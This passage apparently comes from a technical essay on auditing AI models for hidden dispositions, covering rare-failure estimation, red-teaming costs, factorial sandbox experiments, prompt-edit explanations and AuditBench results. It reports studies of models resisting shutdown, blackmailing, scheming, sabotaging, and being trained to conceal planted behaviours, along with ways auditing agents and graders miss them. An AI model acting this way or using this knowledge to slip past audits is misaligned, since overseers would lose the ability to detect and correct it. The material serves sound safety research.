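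Measuring elicitation probabilities can also take a lot of compute. One run per prompt is enough if the auditor can see the probabilities the model assigns to its words and only cares about one specific answer. Otherwise, they have to sample each prompt repeatedly, and 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts is a million responses. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts whose elicitation probabilities are unlikely to be among the highest.

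Another approach is importance sampling, which reweights results as Sen and colleagues did when comparing interventions. The auditor samples prompts from a source where failures are more common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. Suppose a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, and the auditor tests 1,000 prompts from a source where it appears in one in ten. Each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. If 50 of the tests fail, the estimated failure rate in ordinary use is 50 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in 2 million.

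This only works if the auditor can build a source that contains the trigger. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this approach with one that needs no example of a failure. The second method records a model's activations just before the output, splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different runs. About 65,000 runs give over 4 billion combinations, and the estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

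Wu and Hilton tested both approaches, importance sampling and recombining activations, on tiny models with one, two or four layers. Each target was a single word or part of a word that the model would output with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high.

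Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a one-in-a-million chance. Their method was generally more accurate than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but recombining activations did better when underestimates were penalized much more. An auditor deciding whether to clear a very dangerous model might therefore prefer recombining activations, which errs on the high side.

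Auditors can sometimes estimate a failure's probability without being able to find an example of it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because all codes are about equally likely.

Research on longer outputs is more recent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a version of the model whose activations have been altered to make it less safe, then reweights the results to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with only 500 samples. The weighted-ensemble method leaves the model unchanged and spends more of the budget on partly written responses that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Both methods estimate how often a single prompt leads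 to harm, so the auditor still has to find the prompts worth testing.

### Human experts and automated attackers

When episodes differ in cost, an auditor looking for a first failure can rank the options by their chance of producing one per dollar. Suppose an expert's attempt costs $40 and produces a failure one time in 50, while an automated attempt costs $0.20 and produces one one time in 5,000. Finding a failure would then cost $2,000 on average with experts and $1,000 with automation.

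The cost of checking results can reverse the cost ranking. If the automated grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, the auditor will have about 25 false flags to check for every real failure. At $40 per check, checking every flag raises the cost of finding one real failure through automated testing to $2,040.

Comparing methods by the same number of attempts ignores differences in cost. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated search found 47 confirmed failures in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. An expert's query presumably costs more than an automated one, which would widen the gap, but the cost of setting up and checking the automated search would narrow it. The auditor also needs to know whether the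 experts found any failures that the automated search missed.

Which attacker model is better can depend on the size of the budget. To choose between a cheap attacker and one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, Jones and colleagues tested a few hundred prompts from each, then forecast the worst prompt that each could find with the full budget. In one case, the expensive model wrote better prompts and improved faster with more attempts, but the forecast was correct that the cheap one would do better, because the auditor could afford ten times as many of its prompts. Across 223 settings, the forecasts identified the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that was better in more of the settings. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the two attackers' results differed by a factor of more than 100.

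A longer search also raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing more tasks does for a fine-tuning probe. If the auditor runs ten independent copies of the invented red-team batch and counts any failure as a positive result, the hit rate rises from 30% to 97% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 18%. A positive result then raises the probability of the disposition to only 37%, compared with 62.5% after a single batch. Counting any failure as a positive discards information about how many batches failed, and the auditor can recover some of it by recording that number.

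## Which conditions should sandbox trials vary?

Neither a successful red-team attack nor a single alarming sandbox run explains why the model misbehaved. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) studied a well-known example, in which the AI safety organisation Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown script. In the scenario, an agent requests maths problems one at a time and must submit all the answers at the end. The third problem comes with a warning that the next request will shut down the agent's machine, so an agent that allows the shutdown can't finish its task.

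A model's resistance to shutdown has at least three possible explanations, each with a different prediction. A model that values its own survival should still resist after it has finished the maths, whereas one that is only pursuing its stated goal should stop resisting then. If the model is confused about which instruction takes priority, clearer instructions should reduce its resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran each version of the scenario 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted any response other than immediate obedience as a failure.

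| Version of the scenario | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions mention a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also put shutdown above every other instruction | 100% |
| Same as the previous row, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

These results fit a mixture of goal pursuit and confusion better than a drive to survive. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, the model's reasoning also showed signs of confusion about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

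Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a weaker tendency towards self-preservation could still exist. They tested the threat of replacement only with the clearest instructions, which had already raised compliance to 100%. A threat that would have lowered compliance from 84% to 70% under the less clear instructions might have no visible effect under the clearest ones. An auditor would learn more by testing the threat with both sets of instructions.

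Some readers objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the reasoning that worries them, whether or not the model cares about its own survival. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that a goal that instructions can override is less dangerous than one a model carries from one situation to the next. One reader suggested a relevant test, in which the conflicting goal is created by fine-tuning instead of stated in the prompt.

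### One feature at a time or all at random

Suppose an auditor can run 1,300 trials to test 12 features of a scenario, each either present or absent. Changing one feature at a time requires 13 versions of the scenario, a baseline and one for each feature. With 100 trials of each version, the auditor estimates each feature's effect by comparing 100 trials with the 100 baseline trials.

Alternatively, the auditor can toss a coin for each feature in each trial to decide whether to include it. Each feature is then present in about 650 trials and absent in about as many. The other 11 features vary in the same way in both groups, so their effects roughly cancel out, and every trial provides information about all 12 features. Statisticians call an experiment that varies several features together a factorial design, an approach Ronald Fisher argued for in the 1920s in his work on crops.

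The standard error, which measures the typical error in the difference between two rates, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

Here $p$ is the rate of misbehaviour, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of trials with and without the feature. If $p$ is about 20%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points when the auditor changes one feature at a time, about 2.5 times the 2.2 points they get by varying all the features at random. Changing one feature at a time would take 8,450 trials to match that precision. The auditor can narrow the gap slightly by running more trials of the baseline, because all 12 comparisons use it. With 291 baseline trials and 84 of each other version, the error is still 2.2 times as large as in the random design.

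The random design is harder to build because every combination of features has to make sense. Järviniemi and colleagues struggled to create environments where they could vary all 12 features independently, and they consider this the main limit on how many environments they could study.

### When features interact

The advantage of the random design assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. Suppose instead that a model deletes a message in 40% of trials when it faces replacement and nobody is monitoring it, and never does so otherwise. An auditor who starts with a monitored, unthreatened model and changes one feature at a time will find nothing, because neither change alone leads to deletion. In the random design, the threat of replacement appears to raise the rate from 0% to 20%. The auditor learns that the threat matters, but the 20% is an average of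 40% without monitoring and 0% with it.

This average shrinks as the behaviour requires more features to coincide. Each feature appears to raise the rate by 5 points if the behaviour requires four, but by only 0.3 points if it requires eight. That is about two cases in 650 trials, which the auditor could easily miss. Starting from the alarming run and removing one feature at a time would identify all eight, since removing any of them stops the behaviour. But, as with patching, that approach fails if either of two features is enough to cause the behaviour. Changing single features therefore works well for explaining a particular failure, while random variation is better for finding which of many features generally matter.

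The random design also lets the auditor estimate interactions, but less precisely. To find out whether monitoring changes the effect of a threat, the auditor has to compare four groups of about 325 trials each, and the standard error is twice as large as for a single feature's effect. An interaction half the size of a feature's main effect would take 16 times as many trials to detect as reliably. Twelve features form 66 pairs, so testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false alarms. A practical compromise is to use random variation to find the three most influential features, then test all eight combinations of those three.

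### Twelve features in 11 environments

Järviniemi and colleagues used random variation for their more than 600,000 samples, and published their research questions and planned analysis in advance. They called six of their 12 features strategic, because these should affect what a goal-driven agent gains or loses by misbehaving:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
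- whether the model faces a threat such as replacement
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private.

The non-strategic features included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date.

The statistical model was a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{misbehaviour})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1+c_2+\dots+c_{12})}}$$

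Each pairing of a model and an environment has its own baseline $b$, and each $c$ depends on the setting of one feature. Adding 0.69 to the sum doubles the odds of misbehaviour, which could raise its probability from 1% to 2% or from 33% to 50%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are 4 percentage points.

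Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to act against people's wishes and instructions about independence had the largest effects. UK AISI estimates the effect of a stated goal or a goal conflict at roughly a factor of 1.5. When either had a clear effect on a model in an environment, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 features explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. This share would probably differ with another set of features, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

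Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect on the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the misbehaviour. But the models may have missed the cue about consequences, which was often subtler than the several paragraphs that described a goal conflict.

Some of the other results depend heavily on particular environments. Recent Claude models reacted strongly to goal conflict, but mostly in a scenario where a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase. When there was a conflict, the models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as misbehaviour but may have been sensible caution. When this and three other ambiguous environments were excluded, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts were much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

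Another of the four environments shows how confusion can look like misconduct. The model has to review transcripts for cheating and recommend whether to deploy an AI system. Llama 3.3 70B gave the bad recommendation in 7,107 of 7,118 trials, but many models in this environment had failed to read all the transcripts.

The logistic model may also be missing interactions between features. In a check on a few model-environment pairs, it explained on average about half of the variation that the scenario's features could predict, even with extra features specific to each environment, and the 12 main features often explained much less. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only a few interactions and found none that were significant.

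Among the extra features, rewording the user's request made practically no difference, but whether a security alert looked theatrical mattered a lot. The auditor should therefore spend more trials on features that change what the situation means than on small changes of wording. *AM-Bench* (2026) offers a checklist of perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning, adapted from research on fraud. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) add the agent's set-up, such as its system prompt and tools. In their four settings, models almost never schemed by default. Prompt passages written to encourage goal-directed behaviour could produce high rates of scheming, but passages from real products rarely did.

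### Scenarios tuned until the model misbehaves

Because misbehaviour is rare, researchers often adjust a scenario until the model misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which the search for a result creates the pattern that researchers report. Suppose an auditor writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the model is threatened with replacement, and runs each version 20 times. The true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in every version, and the threat has no effect. The worst version will still, by chance, show a rate of about 16% on average. If the auditor then removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably fall to around 5%, and the threat will seem to have tripled it.

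Running new trials of the chosen version, both with and without the threat, removes this kind of luck but leaves a subtler bias. The auditor may have found wording that really produces misbehaviour, but only in combination with the rest of that version. Almost any change could then reduce the rate, including one unrelated to self-preservation.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this bias by testing each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They kept adjustments that raised the average rate of misbehaviour, so they weren't tuning the scenario to the combination they most suspected.

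However, they chose some settings more often because they expected those settings to produce more misbehaviour. For example, 89% of trials included a stated goal, so the tuning may have favoured scenarios with one. An uneven split also reduces precision. With 1,300 trials and similar rates of misbehaviour in both groups, an 89-to-11 split makes the standard error 1.6 times as large as an even split does. None of these safeguards makes the scenarios more typical of ordinary use.

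*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) generated scenarios with a long-term goal and a hint that encouraged the agent to pursue it, and kept only those in which at least one model schemed. It then tested models in the 400 remaining scenarios without the hint, varying whether the agent had the goal and whether it was under pressure, such as a threat to end its contract. Without the goal or pressure, models schemed in 22% to 32% of trials. The goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81%. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points, and it also added little when the agent had the goal.

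This is a good example of testing two features in all four combinations, but the selection probably exaggerates the goal's effect, because every scenario qualified with a goal present. Some of the goals were also close to instructions to misbehave, such as creating dependencies that would guarantee the agent's continued deployment. The results are therefore better evidence of obedience to a stated goal than of any goal of the model's own. The absolute rates are doubtful too. When Ruan and colleagues compared their grading model with human labels, it caught every case of scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83%. All three figures can hold only if it also flagged all, or nearly all, of the transcripts that people had judged harmless.

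A placebo edit is another safeguard against circular analysis. Thomson (2026) describes Prism, a set of AI agents that design and run such experiments. In one investigation, the agents removed two passages from a blackmail scenario that encouraged the model to act without waiting for people. For the placebo, they replaced the passages with neutral sentences of the same length. If misbehaviour falls equally in both versions, disrupting a finely tuned prompt is a more likely cause than removing the encouragement.

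In this case, removing the encouragement changed the form of the blackmail more than its frequency. By one automated grader's count, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 85% to 62.5%. In an independent check of 25 transcripts from each version, the model used its leverage in all 50, but direct threats fell from 80% to 56%. The grader had missed some of the veiled threats. An auditor should therefore check the grader on transcripts from every version, because an edit can make a behaviour harder for the grader to detect without making it rarer.

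### Testing explanations with prompt edits

Long agent trials are an expensive way to test every possible explanation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) introduce CHIVE, an automated method that explains behaviour by editing prompts:

1. Run the target model 30 times on each of a large set of prompts.
2. Have a second model, the investigator, pick out unexpected behaviours and write a yes-or-no question that identifies each one in a response.
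3. Let the investigator try 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, collect 30 new responses and count how many show the behaviour.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but with a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returned numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9. The input names caused the mistake. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

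An investigation costs about $1 to $2 for the investigator, plus the cost of running the target model. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper investigator could investigate successfully for under a tenth of the price.

They also tested whether interpretability tools could predict an edit's effect without running it. A strong language model read the original transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. It could also use one of three tools that read the target's activations. One answered questions about the activations, another described them in ordinary language, and the third split them into labelled features.

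None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models. For Gemma, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one changed by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across various limits on the predictor's tool use. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely how they were related. The tool that wrote descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

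The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had planted. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as an idea unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. Their result doesn't apply to activation patching, which they excluded because it is too close to running the experiment. An auditor who can run an edit should do so instead of using a tool to predict the result. The tools could still be useful for causes that no edit can isolate, though this result is a reason for caution there too.

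### From prompt edits to full trials

An auditor could test edits on single steps to decide which features to vary in long sandbox trials. Karvonen and colleagues cut multi-turn conversations just before each of the model's turns and treated each piece as a separate prompt. An auditor could similarly cut a sandbox transcript just before the alarming action, edit one feature, and sample the next step 30 times. If a full trial takes 200 steps, testing 12 edits and an unedited baseline this way takes 390 steps, about as many as two full trials.

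This screen can only find large effects. With 30 responses per version and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points. CHIVE excludes behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of responses, but many dangerous behaviours are much rarer. The auditor would need about 680 responses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%.

Testing a single step can also miss behaviour that builds up over a long trial. If a model has a 1% chance of misbehaving at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, but 30 samples of one step have only a 26% chance of showing it.

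Another problem is that the model took all the earlier steps before the edit. Suppose it has already written that nobody is checking its work. Adding a notice about monitoring to the start of the transcript contradicts that statement, and the model may continue with its earlier plan. In a full trial, the notice might have stopped it from making that plan.

Choosing the transcript because it went badly also reintroduces circular analysis. The auditor should resample the unedited transcript to get a fair baseline and include some transcripts in which nothing went wrong.

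The screen is therefore better for choosing promising features than for ruling others out. The auditor can run full trials on the features with the largest effects, one or two that seemed to have no effect, and any that theory suggests matter, such as monitoring. If a feature that looked unimportant turns out to matter in the full trials, the auditor should stop relying on the screen for that kind of behaviour.

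### How much evidence a claim needs

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many claims of human-like misalignment go further than the evidence. They cite research on shutdown resistance as an example, saying the experiments lack the controls to rule out simpler explanations. When they rescored the same responses with different grading models and slightly different cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

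One framework divides evidence about a model's behaviour into three levels. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular set-up. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably causes a harmful effect in realistic conditions. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions that test other explanations. Repeating one sandbox scenario provides only behavioural evidence, however many trials are run. Varying the conditions can provide causal evidence about which features of the situation produce the behaviour, though it may not reveal which internal process is responsible.

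Gupta and colleagues object to presenting uncertain findings as settled, but they agree that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring, further tests or a public report. Waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous when a mistake might be catastrophic.

The distinction also helps an auditor decide how much to spend on explaining a behaviour. If the company would withhold the model whatever the cause, experiments on the cause have no value for that decision. They are worth much more when the cause determines the remedy. If ambiguous instructions caused the resistance to shutdown, a clearer prompt may be enough, but a model that valued its own survival might need retraining.

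## How well can an auditor predict what each method will reveal?

The invented menu came with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for every experiment. For a real menu, the auditor usually has to take these rates from tests on model organisms. The largest set of such tests is AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026.

### 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of several copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours included flattering the user, opposing AI regulation and favouring Russia's interests. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and the other half from invented documents that described it. Many copies revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to hide it. A milder form of this secrecy training only showed the model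 good answers, while a stricter form also penalised it for revealing the behaviour. The full set has 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and form of secrecy training.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had another tool. After a fixed amount of work, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted one. It investigated every model 16 times with each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

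| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and any one of those three tools, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and ready-made Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

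In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any chat. User sampling has the target write the user's next message, and prefilling starts the target's reply with words the investigator chose. None of these three methods helped until a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Petri, an automated auditor, turns short scenario descriptions into long conversations, and the investigator could read the 50 most alarming. Honesty steering shifts the target's activations in a direction that separates honest from dishonest replies.

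Success depended at least as much on how the target had been trained as on the tool. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, but 22.2% for models that learned from chats and had the stricter kind. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% in the easier group. In the harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

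### Evidence that the investigator misses

Sheshadri and colleagues also had a model judge each tool's output directly, without an investigator. Some tools produced good evidence of the planted behaviour but didn't help the investigator find it. One reason is that the investigator didn't always use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the investigator never used it. It also wasted prefills on words the target would probably have said anyway.

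Other tools were distracting. Investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which none of the 14 behaviours involves. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

The third problem was turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into labelled features, flagged "competitive programming" formats in this model, but investigators responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

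A hit rate therefore describes a tool as used by a particular investigator. A person or a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might close some of the gap. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on single transcripts, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. This was an easy test because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

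### Human teams and automated agents

Marks and colleagues ran an earlier game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please the programs that score its answers in training, even where those programs are wrong, and to keep this objective secret. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams found the objective. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques the teams used. Four teams and one model are too few to establish a hit rate, since a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99% would fit that result.

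Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Working alone, the agent succeeded 13% of the time. Reading-group notes by Boyer (2025) put one run at three to eight hours. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent agents with a 13% chance each would find the objective at least once in 43% of attempts, so the extra agents must have helped much less than independent ones would have. Anthropic reports that single agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. The combined system could also have failed to recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both success rates.

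Another agent from the same project received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A separate agent held hundreds of conversations without knowing what to look for and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Turning success rates into a ranking

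If an auditor uses the AuditBench success rates as hit rates, keeps the 10% prior, and assumes a 5% false-alarm rate for both methods, the expected information gain is 0.052 bits for chat alone and 0.123 bits for text completion with a helper. But AuditBench contains no harmless models, so both false-alarm rates are unknown. If text completion's rate were above about 17% and chat's stayed at 5%, chat would be more informative. Rates that high are plausible, given that the human investigators in the sandbagging game at first accused all three harmless models.

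The scoring rule adds to the problem because it requires ten guesses, so an investigator can't report that it found nothing. If the guesses are all different, even the best configuration gets less than 6% of them right on average, and the auditor has to spend part of the budget checking the rest.

The existing runs could supply part of the missing figure. For opposition to AI regulation, 52 of the 56 models are negative examples, so an auditor could calculate a false-alarm rate for that behaviour by counting how often the investigator wrongly named it in them. Measuring how often the investigator would report a hidden disposition in a model that has none requires testing many harmless models. Showing with 95% confidence that this false-alarm rate is below 5% takes 59 harmless models with no false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues had two, so their perfect score is compatible with a false-alarm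 rate as high as 84%.

### What an average hides

On one of the models that oppose AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 of 16, because it showed features related to AI governance and the investigator then asked about AI policy. But on average the tool helped little in any group of models. In an average over 14 behaviours, a loss of 3.4 percentage points on each of the other 13 would cancel this 44-point gain.

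Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case from 672 pairings of a tool and a model. If the autoencoder made no difference, a gap this large would still appear a little under 1% of the time, so a few of the 672 pairings could show one by luck. Some other tools had results on the same model that were too strong to be luck. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15.

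None of the white-box tools helped find another behaviour, giving researchers from Anthropic only praise. User sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two models with milder secrecy training, and in 14 of 16 on the other. When the target had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up.

Petri has a similar strength despite its low average. In 41 of 64 runs, investigators with its transcripts recognised a model that defers to users' mistakes, compared with 17 for those with chat alone. They did worse than those with chat alone on a model that withholds information to protect animals, with 37 successes compared with 60.

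An auditor with a particular suspicion should therefore look up the hit rate for the most similar behaviour and ignore the average. Other auditors have to use the average, which is less precise than it looks. Each configuration had 896 runs, which would give a standard error of 1.6 points if they were independent. But those runs covered only 14 behaviours, and the auditor may be looking for a different one. If success rates typically differ from the average by 35 points from one behaviour to another, a sample of 14 behaviours gives a standard error of about 9 points.

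### Are planted dispositions easier to find?

Hit rates for planted dispositions may not hold for dispositions that arise in ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, in two small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. Four white-box tools still found the quirks at very different rates depending on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the quirk examples into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally harder still to find when the model learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Real dispositions probably arise during normal training, which suggests that benchmark hit rates for white-box tools are too high.

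Tests may also make a tool look worse than it is, because planting a behaviour can damage the test model's other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that in 80 models with a hidden decision rule, the original training had cut the quality of ordinary chat to 86% of the starting model's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words, tended to improve more at revealing the rule in models whose general abilities recovered more. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens's performance correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. Both findings are correlations in small models.

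Mistakes in building the models matter too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the examples in their stricter secrecy training taught models to write the user's next message after finishing their own. They retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The corrected success rate for chat alone is 35.5%, compared with the figure of about 37% they reported in March 2026. Behaviours can also be planted too weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and kept only the seven that showed their behaviour clearly enough. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model barely shows the behaviour.

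Behaviours that nobody planted would make a better test, and Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that had helped with planted behaviours gave no benefit on these. The fine-tuning method has a more encouraging result. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Researchers trained the model on examples of all three behaviours. Updating 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% of the full effect for the false claims and none of it for the other two. The method was therefore right in all three cases, but one hit and two correct negatives are still far too few to estimate its hit rate or its correct-negative rate.

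### Ranking with uncertain rates

When the evidence is this thin, an auditor can give each rate a range and check whether the ranking stays the same across those ranges. Suppose the rates in the invented menu had the following ranges, with the prior still at 10%.

| Invented experiment | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Lowest gain per unit of cost (bits) | Original estimate (bits) | Highest gain per unit of cost (bits) |
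|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching sweep | 40–60% | 10–30% | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.091 |
| Red-team batch | 15–45% | 1–5% | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning probe | 60–95% | 10–40% | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Sandbox campaign | 40–80% | 2–10% | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

The ranges overlap so much that the original order means little. The small differences between the first three estimates are a poor reason to choose one experiment over another. The auditor might do better to choose by convenience or spend some of the budget measuring the rates.

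One robust rule is to choose the experiment with the best worst case. Here that is the red-team batch, narrowly ahead of the sandbox campaign, which came last in the original ranking. This rule protects the auditor from relying on a method that barely works, but it favours methods with narrow ranges, which are often just the ones researchers have studied most. It also ignores how likely the worst case is.

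For a single result, the auditor can use the average of the plausible rates, provided that their uncertainty about the method is independent of whether this model has the disposition. Uncertainty does more harm when they repeat the experiment. If the sandbox campaign's hit rate is 40% and the auditor assumed it was higher than that, every campaign that finds nothing will make them too confident that the model lacks the disposition.

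Predictions of how much testing an audit needs may also be less reliable than predictions of which tests work. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) studies audits that check whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions. Calibration runs explained 83% to 98% of the variation in later audits' power (their chance of detecting contamination). But the sample sizes calculated from the calibration with a standard formula were too small in all nine cases, at 54% to 86% of what the audit needed. If the same errors occurred in an audit for hidden dispositions, the auditor would need up to 1.9 times the planned number of trials.

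### A wrong prior

Auditors can't get a prior from AuditBench either. Nobody knows how common dangerous dispositions are in newly trained models, so one reasonable auditor might start with a 1% probability that a model has one and another with 50%.

With the original rates, the ranking by information per unit of cost is the same at 1% as at 10%, with the red-team batch first. At 50%, the fine-tuning probe ranks first with 0.074 bits, just ahead of the patching sweep at 0.073, and the red-team batch falls to third with 0.061. The sandbox campaign is last in all three cases.

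The prior has a much larger effect on the verdict. A positive result from a sandbox campaign raises a 1% prior to 11% and a 50% prior to 92%. A low prior can also mean that no single result on the menu would change the decision. If wrongly releasing a dangerous model is three times as bad as wrongly withholding a harmless one, the auditor should withhold the model when the probability is above 25%, and no single positive result on the menu can raise a 1% prior that far. The auditor should therefore report how much more likely the result is if the disposition is present than if it is absent (12 times for the sandbox campaign), so that readers can apply it to their own prior.

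### Dispositions nobody listed

Evidence can correct a wrong prior on a listed disposition, but it can't raise the probability of a disposition that isn't on the list, which has a prior of zero. Suppose an auditor gives a 90% probability to "harmless" and 10% to "preserves itself", and then sees results that had a probability of 0.1% if the model is harmless and 0.2% if it preserves itself. The auditor concludes that the model is 82% likely to be harmless, although the results were very unlikely under both hypotheses.

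Suppose they had moved 5 percentage points of probability from "harmless" to "something else", and assumed that the strange pattern had a 5% chance of appearing if "something else" were true. The same result would then raise the probability of "something else" to 70%. The 5% likelihood is a guess, because nobody can say exactly what results an unknown disposition would produce, so the 70% is mainly a reason to investigate further. Even without this calculation, an auditor can decide in advance to revise the list of hypotheses if a result is very improbable under all of them.

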